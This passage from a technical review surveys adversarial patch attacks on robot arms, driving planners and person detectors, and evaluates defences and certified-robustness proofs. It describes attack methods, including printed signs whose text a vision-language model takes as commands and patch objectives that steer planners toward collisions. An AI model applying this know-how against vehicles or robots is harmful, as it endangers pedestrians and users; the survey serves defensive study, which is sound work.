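Even the better patch lowered the robot's success rate on π0 by only 8.5 percentage points, and the comparison did not include a harmless patch as a control. Han and colleagues later tested Lu and colleagues' method on π0-FAST, a relative of π0. The model failed in 26.0% of runs with the adversarial patch and in 20.8% with a harmless one, so very little of the effect had carried over.

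Liu and colleagues had more success with a different surrogate, FastWAM, a world action model, which is a type of robot model that also learns to predict how the scene will change. Their patches reduced π0's completion rate from 93% to about 25%. According to the paper, the attack used no information about π0 beyond its public name. The placement of the patch partly explains the result.

### What an unfamiliar object does by itself

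Liu and colleagues placed a 25 cm square patch beneath the object the robot had to pick up, and repeated the runs with a random pattern of the same size in the same place. Each figure is the share of 400 simulated runs that the robot completed. The optimised patch is the one made with D_C.

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
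| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

The optimised pattern matters, but for FastWAM more than half of the drop came from placing any colourful square under the object. Han and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind on OpenVLA, where a harmless picture raised the failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%. A robot test that compares only "patch" with "no patch" therefore overstates the effect of the optimisation.

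The patch's position mattered about as much as its pattern. When Liu and colleagues moved the optimised patch to the lower right of the table, the five models completed between 82.5% and 91% of tasks, and most did no worse than with the random patch under the object. Wang and colleagues also found that a patch did more damage where the model's attention was high than at a random position, but Lu and colleagues concluded from three filmed trials that the position of their patch made no difference. I would put more weight on the thousands of runs that suggest position matters, even though they were simulated.

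Because the effect depends on the patch's position, an attacker could also choose which object the robot mishandles by moving the printed sheet, without optimising the patch again. Liu and colleagues tested six tasks in which the robot has to move two objects, and they placed the patch under the second object. Across 300 runs, the robots completed the whole task 2% to 3% of the time, depending on the patch. In 87% to 90% of the failed runs, they still handled the first object correctly.

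### Printed patches in front of real arms

All four robot studies also printed their patches, but only one gives success rates for both conditions.

| Study | Robot | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ROKAE arm, fixed overhead camera | Two tasks, 50 runs each with and without the patch | Completed tasks fell from 72% to 12% and from 58% to 8% |
| Lu and colleagues | Not named | Three tasks, apparently three runs each | All runs with the patch failed |
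| Han and colleagues | Franka arm, fixed camera | One task, number of runs not given | Arm stood still while the patch was in view |
| Liu and colleagues | Named only in the supplement | Given only in the supplement | Patches "disrupt" the tasks |

In the test by Wang and colleagues, OpenVLA controlled the arm, and a stiff support kept the 18 cm square patch facing the camera. The arm put a bottle into a pot in 36 of 50 runs without the patch and 6 of 50 with it. It moved a toy tiger between bowls in 29 runs without the patch and 4 with it. Chance cannot explain differences this large. The researchers ran no trials with a plain card or a random print, so the presence of an unfamiliar object might explain some of the effect.

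Lu and colleagues describe their robot test as qualitative. If the nine failures came from nine runs, the true failure rate could be as low as 72% (one-sided 95% limit). They also report no completion rate for the same robot without the patch. Their test was the more demanding one in another respect, because the attackers had no access to the model that controlled the robot.

The same paper explains why physical transfer should be harder than transfer in simulation. Recordings of real robots contain more clutter, noise, motion blur and perspective distortion, so the patch has to work in a wider range of images. A real robot also smooths its trajectory, and its mechanics can absorb some bad commands that would ruin a simulated run. This plausibly explains why patches made from real recordings had weaker results, but it is hard to reconcile with the real robot failing every time. In a larger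 trial, the robot would probably have succeeded in some runs.

As a different kind of control, Han and colleagues inserted and removed their printed patch within a single run. Their robot arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket, and it stopped when the patch came into the camera's view. The arm resumed when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that something about the printed sheet stopped the arm. Inserting an ordinary photograph in the same way would have shown whether the pattern was responsible.

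### Distance, moving cameras and people

The two robots these papers identify are arms at a fixed workspace, filmed by a fixed camera at short range. The closest public equivalent would be a robot that prepares drinks behind a counter, where a customer might leave a printed card in the camera's view. If the robot moves through a crowd, an attacker would have serious difficulty making the patch appear large enough in the camera's image.

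The default patch of Lu and colleagues covered 5% of the image. When they reduced it to 3%, the completion rate of OpenVLA-oft rose from 61.5% to 79.8%. The patches of Han and colleagues worked at smaller sizes when the attackers knew the model. They caused failures in 77% of runs at 2% of the image, but had only a modest effect at 1% or less. A square that fills 5% of the image is 322 pixels wide with the camera used in earlier examples (a focal length of 1,000 pixels) and an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. To appear that large, a print must be 32 cm wide at a distance of 1 m and 3.2 m wide at 10 m. A 30 cm shirt print fills 4% of the image at 1 m but drops below 1% at about 2 m.

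A mobile robot's camera moves, so a patch shifts within the image and may leave it, whereas the patches on the table stayed in view for the whole task. But a pedestrian can walk beside a slow robot and hold a printed patch close to its camera.

None of these four studies reports a test on a robot that navigates through a building or along a street. Wang and colleagues' overview of earlier work includes *Adversary is on the Road* (2024), which used patches against visual SLAM, where a robot uses camera images to build a map and locate itself on it. An error in the map or position could send a robot to the wrong place even if it recognised every person on the way. The best physical evidence on moving machines comes from the drone flights by Hanfeld and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues.

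Task failure, the outcome that researchers count, is also a poor measure of danger to people. A task can fail because the arm froze, dropped a bottle or ran out of time. Freezing is often the safest thing a robot can do near people, but it is dangerous if the robot is crossing a road or blocking an exit. No trial in the table had a person within the arm's reach or measured how fast the arm moved after an error. Researchers have begun to develop defences for VLA models, but these defences would also need tests that cover such conditions before anyone could relate them to injuries.

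### Planners that choose among ready-made paths

Some end-to-end driving planners start with a fixed set of possible paths and choose one. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four public planners of this type. Each converts the camera images into a bird's-eye-view feature map, scores every candidate path and outputs the highest-scoring one. The largest chooses among 16,384 candidates. None checks the chosen path for collisions.

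Small changes in a planner's scores can make it choose a very different path. Suppose it gives a score of 2.3 to a path that brakes behind the car in front and 2.1 to one that continues at the same speed. A patch that lowers the first score by 0.15 and raises the second by 0.10 reverses their order, so the planner outputs the path that leads into the car. The patch does this without making anything in the output vanish or receive a wrong label.

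Choosing the highest score is an abrupt step that gives the optimisation no gradient to follow. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore replace it, during optimisation only, with a weighted average of all the paths,

τ̂ = Σ softmax(β ℓ_v) τ_v

where τ_v is a candidate path, ℓ_v its score, and softmax a function that turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The larger β is, the closer the average comes to the single best path. One part of their objective then rewards

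(1/T) Σ x_t − γ Σ |y_t|

where x_t is how far ahead the car would be at future moment t, y_t how far to the side, and T the number of moments. Maximising this favours paths that go fast and straight, whatever is in the way. Other parts push the path towards the edge of the road or make the car brake abruptly.

The researchers tested patches on recorded drives from the NAVSIM benchmark. The table shows how often the planned path left too little time before a collision, and how often it led to a collision that was the car's fault.

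| Planner | Unsafe time to collision, no patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | Collisions, no patch and optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 4.9% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 1.3% and 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.5% | 9.3% | 10.9% | 9.3% and 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.7% | 2.6% | 8.5% | 2.6% and 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 0.7% and 2.9% |

DiffusionDrive was by far the most vulnerable, and comparison with the random patch shows that most of the increase came from the optimised pattern. GTRS-DP barely changed, but it was the least safe planner to begin with. The paper's "attack success rate" is much less informative than these figures, because by that measure a random patch succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases, compared with 51% to 69% for the optimised one.

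The paper calls these attacks physical, but its main text reports no printed patch. The program pasted the pattern over other vehicles in recorded camera images, scaled to cover half the area of each vehicle's bounding box. On the back of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, that would be a poster more than a metre on each side. The attackers also knew the planner's parameters.

NAVSIM scores a planned path against recorded traffic that doesn't react to the car, so it can't show what would happen a moment later, when a real car would have a new image and could choose a different path. A single bad plan may cause only a twitch of the steering wheel, while a second or two of bad plans could cause a crash. Telling these apart requires a simulation in which the car reacts, as in the SimLingo experiment with patterned pedestrians. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest a separate safety check on the chosen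 path before the car follows it, which production cars may already have.

### Signs with readable commands

An ordinary sentence can mislead a model that processes language. *CHAI* (2025) places readable text on a sign in the camera's view, and the model takes it as a command. The attack succeeded in 68.1% of cases for drone landing, 81.8% for driving and 95.5% for tracking an object from the air. The researchers also tested printed signs against a small robotic vehicle.

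A text sign exploits the model's intended ability to understand writing, whereas a pixel pattern exploits the particular weights of a network and usually looks to people like coloured blotches. The sign should therefore transfer more easily to other models that can read, and it loses little in printing because dark letters on a light background are designed to be legible. The model may transcribe the words correctly but wrongly treat them as an instruction from somebody entitled to give one. A car makes a similar error when it brakes for a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road.

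Unlike changing the robot's written instruction, this kind of attack doesn't require access to the channel through which the user gives orders. The sign only has to be in view, but it must be legible. With the camera from the earlier examples, letters 10 cm high are 10 pixels high at a distance of 10 m, and only about two pixels high after the software shrinks the image to a width of 416 pixels. People can read the sign too, so a strange command is easier to notice than a strange shirt, although a plausible one might pass for a real notice.

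A vehicle can't ignore all text, because it has to obey signs such as "Road closed". The designer has to decide which text the vehicle should obey, and a printed copy of a real sign would defeat any rule based on appearance alone.

The results are weak evidence about cars on sale. A small test vehicle differs from a production car, and the 81.8% figure for driving does not estimate how often a car on the road would obey a sign. A system whose sign recognition can output only a fixed list of sign types cannot turn a sentence into a command. A car with a language model in its planner might be able to, but it may also have a map, a LiDAR and an emergency brake that works independently of the planner. Driving production cars past such signs, as Wang, Xie and colleagues did with altered stop signs in their car park, would show whether any of the cars react.

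## Defences that clean the image or harden the detector

A manufacturer can try to remove a printed pattern from the camera image before the detector processes it, or make the detector less sensitive to such patterns. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* sorts the published methods into four groups: those that remove suspicious parts of the image, those that limit unusually strong signals inside the network, those that train the network on attacked images, and those that put a protective frame around the image. Most of these methods protect detectors that output bounding boxes, and their designers usually tested them on a square patch in front of a person.

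### Finding the patch and removing it

Removal methods blur, black out or repaint any region that looks unlike an ordinary scene, then pass the cleaned image to the detector. They work only if the patch differs measurably from its surroundings and enough of the person remains visible after the patch is removed.

Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) looks for sharp changes in brightness. In simplified form, it calculates how much the image changes around each pixel, scales the result to a value g between 0 and 1, and darkens the pixel to

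x′ = x × (1 − λg)

where λ sets the strength. A patch full of hard edges fades, while an evenly coloured coat stays as it was.

Jedi slides a small window across the image and calculates the entropy of the brightness values inside it,

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

where p_k is the share of pixels with brightness k. A window of a single shade has an entropy of 0 bits. One that is half black and half white has 1 bit, and one in which all 256 shades are equally common has 8 bits. Jedi treats high-entropy regions as suspicious, completes their outline with a small neural network and fills them in to match the surroundings.

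Two other methods train networks to recognise patches. Segment and Complete (SAC) marks the pixels that belong to a patch, extends the rough outline to a full shape and deletes everything inside it. NAPGuard's detector draws a box around the patch. Both methods depend on new patches resembling the ones in their training data.

That dependence showed when Cao and colleagues tested NAPGuard with their own patches. Its average precision (AP) for finding the patch was 99.5% on the Inria photographs, which its training had included, but only 43% to 58% on four other collections. It often drew the box too small or missed the patch, especially with small objects. Another removal method, PAD, mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches.

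A defence's false alarm can hide a person from the detector. In a digital test on rendered figures whose clothes had random, harmless patterns, Faster R-CNN's AP for detecting people fell from 88.5% to 48.5% when SAC processed the images first. On a vehicle, a defence like this could endanger people in boldly patterned clothes.

### Limiting strong signals, and the effect of patch size

Feature Norm Clipping (FNC) works inside the network. A convolutional network describes each part of an image with a feature vector, which is a list of numbers, and adversarial patches tend to produce unusually long vectors. FNC shortens any vector z that exceeds a limit c:

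z′ = z × min(1, c / ‖z‖)

With a limit of 5, the vector (6, 8), which has a length of 10, becomes (3, 4). It keeps its direction but has less influence on later calculations. FNC doesn't require the patch's location or size, but it relies on the attack needing unusually strong features.

The clothing researchers used FNC to test whether a larger patch could overcome a defence that makes no assumption about its size. In their standard setting, the edge of the patch is 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's box. For a box of 40 by 120 pixels, the patch is 25 pixels wide and covers 13% of the box. At 1.5 times the standard size, it is 38 pixels wide and covers 30%. They kept the pattern at 300 by 300 points throughout, so a larger patch covered more of the person without giving the optimisation more points to adjust.

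At the standard patch size, Faster R-CNN with FNC kept an AP above 53% against every patch tested, compared with 37.3% for the undefended detector. Patches made for the undefended detector stayed weak against FNC at larger sizes, with AP above 60%. But patches optimised with FNC in place became much stronger with size, and at 1.5 times the standard size the defended detector did no better than the undefended one.

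Few people could carry a board that wide without attracting attention, so the researchers went on to test clothing.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, give the standard objective, which for a detector amounts to

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for the correct boxes and L for the detector's error. The inner step looks for the change δ that causes the largest error. The outer step then adjusts the parameters to reduce that error, and training repeats both steps on new images.

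The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no colour value may change by more than ε, typically 4 or 8 steps on a scale of 255. This describes faint noise across a whole digital picture. A black print on a light shirt can change a pixel by 200 steps while leaving the road and sky unchanged. Raising ε to 200 would not solve the problem, because the inner step could then erase the people the network must learn to detect.

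Li and colleagues therefore confine the strong changes to a mask M:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ ⊙ M‖∞ ≤ β of L(f_θ(x + δ ⊙ M), y) ]

with β much larger than ε. Their method, PBCAT, places the training patches at random positions inside the boxes, since the network might otherwise learn to locate people by their patches. It divides each patch into 64 squares and keeps the half in which a change would affect the error most. It also adds faint noise to the whole image.

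Training with patches alone gave an AP of 35.4% against the patch of Thys and colleagues, slightly worse than no defence. Adding the noise raised this to 72.8%, and selecting the most influential squares raised it to 77.6%. Larger training patches did not help against adversarial clothes. With 16 squares per patch, doubling the patch's width cut the AP against one type of clothing from 50.8% to 24.6%. The researchers suspect that a large patch destroys so much of the object that the network has little left to learn from.

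### A frame that works against the patch

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame*, leave the detector as it is and add a patterned border around every image. They optimise the border s in competition with a patch t:

the patch minimises E[ max S(x, t, s) ]

the frame minimises E‖f(x, t, s) − f(x)‖

S is the set of box confidences, and f is the detector's full output. The program optimises the patch to lower the highest confidence while the frame is in place, and optimises the frame to restore the output the detector would give for the plain image. It alternates between the two, ten steps at a time, then keeps the final frame for all images. The defence depends on one fixed border counteracting many different patches anywhere in the picture.

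In the developers' own tests on the Inria photographs, the frame raised Faster R-CNN's AP from 49.2% to 69.3% against Thys and colleagues' patch. When they optimised new patches with the frame in place, AP fell to 59.4%. On unattacked images, the frame lowered AP by only 0.3 percentage points.

In contrast, Li and colleagues found that their version of the same defence lowered the plain detector's AP from 96.2% to 69.1% without an attack and from 37.3% to 19.3% under attack. The benefit evidently depends on how the frame was trained or fitted to the image, so a manufacturer could not assume that it would achieve the original figures.

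### Why the attacker must know about the defence

A defence can look strong only because nobody has optimised a pattern against it. In the digital part of the clothing study, a detector with ordinary adversarial training had an AP of 62.7% against a texture made for the undefended detector, but 6.0% against one made for the trained detector itself. Testing against the second kind of texture, an adaptive attack, shows how much protection remains once the attacker has studied the defence.

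Some defences also disrupt the gradient calculations that guide the attack's optimisation. The attack may then fail even though a successful pattern exists, which is called gradient masking. One failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence of security, and researchers should try several and report the most damaging. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this with three attacks in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. Against one version of their defence, two attacks left an AP of about 72% and the third lowered it to 58.8%, so testing only those two would have overstated the protection by about 13 percentage points.

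Li and colleagues compared 13 defences in adaptive white-box tests. The table gives the AP of Faster R-CNN for some of them. The first two result columns use the Inria photographs, and the last two use rendered people wearing AdvTexture (the repeating fabric pattern) and AdvCaT (the camouflage).

| Defence | No attack | Patch of Thys and colleagues | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
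| LGS | 95.9% | 24.1% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| SAC | 96.2% | 57.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 47.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| FNC | 96.8% | 53.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Defensive frame | 69.1% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial training, faint noise only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Several removal methods help against a small patch, but none helps much against clothing, perhaps because they depend on seeing enough of the person around the pattern. Training the detector on faint noise that can't be printed protected better against clothing than any of the methods designed for patches.

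An attacker may not need to know which defence a car uses, as the filmed clothing test shows. This matters because a stranger in the street would not know the defence, and defences that keep switching between detectors try to make it even harder to work out.

### One outfit against nine defences

For that test, published in October 2025, the researchers optimised four textures on a rendered 3D figure: one against the undefended Faster R-CNN, one against a version with adversarial training, one against a version with FNC, and one against all three together. They had each texture printed on fabric and sewn into a shirt and trousers.

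Two actors, whose reported heights ranged from 178 to 188 cm, turned in circles in front of a camera about 4 m away. The researchers took frames at even intervals and marked the true bounding boxes by hand. They counted a person as hidden if no "person" box had both a confidence above 0.5 and an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each is based on 128 frames.

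Besides the methods described above, the test included two hybrids. IDBD combines entropy with brightness gradients to find a patch. APE uses the network's internal features to locate suspicious regions and clips the features only in those regions. The table gives the share of frames in which each outfit hid its wearer.

| Detector | Outfit for undefended detector | Outfit for adversarial training | Outfit for FNC | Outfit for all three |
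|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 76.6% | 7.8% | 64.8% |
| FNC | 95.3% | 46.9% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| LGS | 28.1% | 78.9% | 13.3% | 82.8% |
| IDBD | 25.0% | 50.8% | 56.3% | 69.5% |
| SAC | 96.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 96.1% |
| APE | 92.2% | 65.6% | 75.0% | 94.5% |
| Defensive frame | 72.7% | 71.1% | 33.6% | 81.3% |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 83.6% | 96.9% | 87.5% |
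| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 96.1% |

The outfit made for all three detectors hid its wearer from the undefended detector in 96.06% of frames according to the paper's abstract, or 96.09% according to its results table. It hid the wearer from each of the nine defended detectors in at least 64.84% of frames, although seven of the nine defences were not used in the optimisation.

For every outfit, the detector's results with SAC or NAPGuard were the same as with no defence, apparently because neither found enough of the pattern to change any outcome. Adversarial training reduced the success rate of the outfit made for the undefended detector from 96.1% to 5.5%, so it protects well against someone who copies a published pattern without considering the defence.

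The outfit's success rate varied widely with viewing angle over a full turn. Most defences worked best from the side, where less of the pattern is visible to the camera. From the front, the outfit succeeded in more than 80% of frames against every defence, so a robot approaching the wearer head-on would have detected them in fewer than one frame in five. At other distances, the success rate averaged over all angles stayed above 20% against every defence.

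The test can count a box around only part of the body as a miss, so it is open to the objection that Cao and colleagues raised about earlier studies. The results include no control with ordinary clothes, but the adversarially trained detector found the same two actors in about 95% of frames when they wore the first outfit, so its much higher miss rate with the last outfit must come mostly from the pattern. The test used a research detector without tracking or other sensors.

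### Newer defences and who has tested them

Zhang and colleagues combined removal of the adversarial pattern with adversarial training. Their method splits the image into levels of detail with a wavelet transform, which repeatedly halves the resolution and records the contrast lost at each step, from fine speckle to broad blotches. The software blurs regions with unusually strong contrast at any level, then passes the image to a detector trained on faint noise. A strong pattern should trigger the blurring, while a weak one should fall within the range that adversarial training covers.

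To support this division of labour, the paper proves that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the wavelet signal at level i changes by at most 2^i ε. But the argument depends on the converse, that a weak wavelet signal implies a small change to the pixels, which does not follow. For example, a plain black shirt and a plain white one both have no contrast within them, yet their pixels differ greatly. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

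The combined defence kept an AP of 68.7% on Faster R-CNN, averaged over two patch attacks and two clothing attacks, all adaptive. The best older method reached 47.0% with the same adversarial training added. On two other detectors, FCOS and YOLOv8, the combined defence averaged 56.2% and 57.8%.

However, both this study and the one on PBCAT tested clothing with AdvTexture and AdvCaT, whose patterns must repeat or look like camouflage. The October 2025 clothes had no such restriction. Against them, a detector with ordinary adversarial training had an AP of 6.0% in the digital test, compared with roughly 30% and 40% against the restricted patterns. PBCAT and the wavelet method might also do considerably worse against unrestricted clothing.

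The physical evidence for the two newer defences is thin. Li and colleagues ran PBCAT on four videos supplied by the designers of the AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes. They report that it detected the wearers in most frames but give no rate. Zhang and colleagues also used existing recordings of these clothes. The clothes predate both defences, so neither test was adaptive.

The results for Jedi cast doubt on Li and colleagues' argument that digital tests are sufficient because printing and filming weaken an attack. Jedi had the highest AP of the nine defences in the digital test of the outfit made for all three detectors, but came fifth when the researchers filmed the clothes. They attribute its good digital result to unrealistic rendering. Printing can also weaken a defence, because it changes the image properties that the defence measures.

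These tests were not independent either. Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University co-wrote the papers on both new defences, the October 2025 clothing test, AdvTexture and AdvCaT. None of the studies reports a physical test in which one of these defences withstood clothing that an unconnected team had designed to defeat it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, which compares 11 defences, leaves attacks printed on clothes and cars to future work.

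### Unseen patches, noise and the cost of protection

A patch detector also has to work on patches that were not in its training data. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested software that only decides whether a picture contains a patch, using ten patches and photographs from two standard datasets. When they trained and tested it on the same patch, the best version was right about 99% of the time. When they trained it on one patch and tested it on the other nine, the best average accuracy was 79.9% on one dataset and 76.9% on the other. If the software were wrong equally often on clean pictures, a camera running at 20 frames per second would trigger about four false alarms every second.

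Kumar and Agarwal then added three kinds of artificial noise to simulate natural disturbances. Accuracy on unfamiliar patches fell by a further five to six percentage points. Noise also made the detectors themselves less reliable. YOLOv8's mean average precision fell from 36.7% to 33.4% with a patch in the picture, and to 15.9% with both a patch and noise. The comparison doesn't include noise alone, so we can't tell whether the two make each other worse or whether noise caused most of the drop by itself. All of these tests were digital.

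How much these defences lower accuracy on unattacked images depends on the test set. On the Inria photographs, where people appear large, PBCAT lowered AP by less than one percentage point and the wavelet method did not lower it. On COCO, a more varied collection with 80 object classes, the wavelet method lowered mean average precision from 37.4% to 34.9%. Li and colleagues leave open whether some loss is unavoidable.

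The defences differ more in speed. Adversarial training adds computation before a machine goes into service but none afterwards, and a fixed frame adds almost none. The wavelet method runs the detector on four versions of each image. For a detector that processes 45 frames per second, four passes in a row would take 89 milliseconds instead of 22, and a car at 60 km/h would travel 1.5 m instead of 0.4 m. Parallel hardware could shorten the delay at extra cost. PAD is very slow because one of its measures takes roughly the square of the computation that an entropy test needs.

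*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, scores 30 defences on criteria that include speed and resource use. Of the 237 papers surveyed, 115 concern defences, but only 33 of those deal specifically with autonomous systems. Most of the other defence papers come from general image research, where a delay of a tenth of a second seldom matters.

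## Proofs of robustness against patches

Every defence in the previous section could still fail against a pattern that nobody has tried. A certified defence comes with a proof instead: for a given image, no patch up to a stated size can change the answer, wherever it lies and whatever its pattern. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, write this as

D(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x)

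where x is a picture without a patch, y is its correct label and D is the classifier together with its defence. A(x) is the set of all pictures that an attacker can make from x by changing the pixels inside one allowed region. The proof also covers attackers who know the model and the defence, so it needs no adaptive attack to back it up.

Even a small region has far too many possible patterns to test one by one. PatchCleanser avoids the problem by covering the patch up.

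### Masks that must cover the patch

The software blanks out a square part of the picture and runs an ordinary classifier on the rest. It doesn't know where the patch is, so it repeats this with masks in different places, spaced so that at least one of them covers the whole patch. If the patch is at most p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least

m = p + s − 1

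pixels wide. Take a picture 224 pixels wide and a patch of 32 pixels, which is 2% of the area. With six mask positions along each side, s is 33 and m is 64. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 63 and the second covers 33 to 96. A patch on pixels 32 to 63 lies under the first mask, and a patch one pixel further along lies under the second. Six positions across and six down give 36 masks, although the patch itself could be in more than 37,000 places.

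The classifier first labels all 36 masked copies. If the labels agree, as they usually do for an unpatched picture, the software outputs that label. If they disagree, the software takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If a copy keeps its label under all the second masks, the software outputs that label. If no copy does, it outputs the majority label.

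Suppose a patch on a stop sign makes a classifier label 34 of 36 masked copies of the image "speed limit". The classifier labels one copy "stop" because the mask covers the patch, and the attacker has arranged for it to label the remaining copy "yield". The "stop" copy no longer contains the patch, so its label stays "stop" under every second mask. The "yield" copy still contains the patch, and its label changes to "stop" when a second mask covers the patch. The software therefore discards "yield" and outputs "stop", even though the classifier labeled most copies "speed limit".

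### Why agreement under every pair is enough

Assume that the classifier gives the unpatched picture its correct label under every pair of masks, including the same mask twice. Let m* be a mask that covers the patch. The patched and unpatched pictures differ only underneath it, so

x′ ⊙ m* = x ⊙ m*

The software has three ways to output a label, and none of them can produce a wrong one:

1. **All first-round labels agree.** The copy with m* has the correct label, so the labels can't all agree on a wrong one.
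2. **A minority label passes the second round.** One of the second masks is m*. It turns the copy into the unpatched picture under two masks, which has the correct label. A wrong minority label therefore meets at least one disagreement and fails.
3. **The majority label wins by default.** If the majority were wrong, the copy with m* would be in the minority. Every second mask would leave it with the correct label, so the software would already have output that label in the second round.

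To certify a test picture, the program has to check 630 pairs of masks (36 × 35 / 2) and 36 single masks, or 666 images in all. In use, it needs to check only 36 images if all the first-round labels agree. Xiang and colleagues measured an average of 672 milliseconds per picture on one graphics processor. A car at 60 km/h travels 11 m in that time. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds, but the share of pictures certified fell from 62.2% to 44.3%.

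### What the certified rate means

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the best version of PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of unpatched pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same classifier without the defence. It certified 62.1% of the pictures against any single square patch covering 2% of the picture, so no such patch can push its accuracy on this test set below 62.1%. It classified another 21.8% correctly without a certificate, and some of those may also resist every such patch.

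The rate falls as the patch grows, from 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide (8% of the picture) to 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide (a quarter of the picture).

These certificates require the correct label, so they exist only for labelled test pictures. Xiang and colleagues state that they do not aim to guarantee the answer for an individual picture in the wild. The certified rate estimates how a machine would do on pictures similar to the test pictures, so it may not apply to scenes such as traffic at dusk.

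A weaker kind of certificate guarantees only that the software will either give the right answer or report an attack. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence of this kind, reached 74.3% in the same researchers' comparison. But anyone with a patch could set off the alarm at will, and a robotaxi has no driver to take over.

### From one label to a list of boxes

Object detection is harder to certify because there is no single answer that should hold for every masked copy. A mask 64 pixels wide can cover a distant pedestrian completely, and a mask over someone's legs shifts the box around them, so the detector's outputs differ between copies even without an attack. The proof therefore has to treat each object separately and define how much of it the detector must find. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) partly addresses this by extending the two rounds of masks to classifiers that give a picture several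 labels, but a label such as "person" doesn't specify where the person is.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) certifies detectors against hiding attacks. Its software draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, the detector runs once on each side with the other side blanked out, which makes 120 masked copies in total. Any line that doesn't cross the patch leaves it entirely on one side, so some copies show part of the person and none of the patch.

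The detector also runs on the full image. The software drops a box detected in a masked copy if more than 60% of it lies inside a box of the same class from the full image. It then merges the remaining boxes and adds them to the output.

An attacker might try to exploit this clean-up by creating a false box that causes the software to drop a good one. However, the false box must then cover 60% of the good box, and so usually part of the person as well. If b is a box from a patch-free copy and g is the true box around the person, the output contains a box that covers more than

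(0.6 × |b| − |b outside g|) / |g|

of the person, where |·| is an area. For a person of 40 by 120 pixels and a box around the upper half, the result is 0.6 × 2,400 / 4,800, or 30%.

The published rates count an object as certified whenever this value is above zero, so finding a small part of a person is enough. The table gives the share of objects certified against one square patch covering 1% of the picture. The researchers set the confidence thresholds so that, without a patch, the detectors found 80% of objects on VOC and 60% on COCO, which limits how high the certified rates can be.

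| Detector and dataset | AP without and with the defence | Patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR, VOC | 94.3% and 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| Swin, VOC | 93.9% and 92.6% | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| YOLOR, COCO | 70.3% and 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| Swin, COCO | 69.6% and 68.9% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

A patch printed on a shirt falls in the last column, where at least three quarters of objects have no certificate. The defence does much better against a poster on a wall meant to hide someone standing elsewhere.

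A limit of 1% is also harsh for distant objects, because it allows a patch 144 pixels wide in a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image. With the camera from the earlier examples, a person 10 m away is about 170 pixels high and 50 wide, so this patch could cover most of the person. A real 30 cm print would be 30 pixels wide at that distance. Certificates for smaller patches would be more relevant to pedestrians that far away, and the rates would probably be higher.

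A certified object may still have an inaccurate bounding box, because the definition sets no upper limit on the box's size. One "person" box across the whole street would satisfy it. A car might brake for that box but could not steer around it. The certificate also does not cover appearing attacks, so a patch may still make the detector report people who are not there.

Running the detector 121 times per picture takes time, although the runs can be done in parallel. Xiang and colleagues report a time of 40 milliseconds per picture on the VOC dataset, using eight graphics processors and other optimisations. They tested only stored pictures, without a printed patch, vehicle or robot.

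### Certifying a picture that may already contain a patch

A car in service has no correct labels to check against, and somebody may already have put a patch in front of its camera. The check could use the classifier's own output instead of the correct label. Zhou, Wei and colleagues prove in *MRCert* (October 2026) that this check can never certify a patched version of a certified picture once the attack has succeeded, because masking the patch brings back the original label, which differs from the output.

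MRCert certifies that every picture that differs from the camera's picture by one patch would receive the same label. The original scene without the patch is one of those pictures, so its label must be the same too. The software therefore has to allow for two patches at once, the real one and a hypothetical second one, and this takes more masks. It issues a certificate in either of two cases:

- The label of the full picture stays the same under every set of three masks.
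- Some first mask gives a label that stays the same under every set of three further masks.

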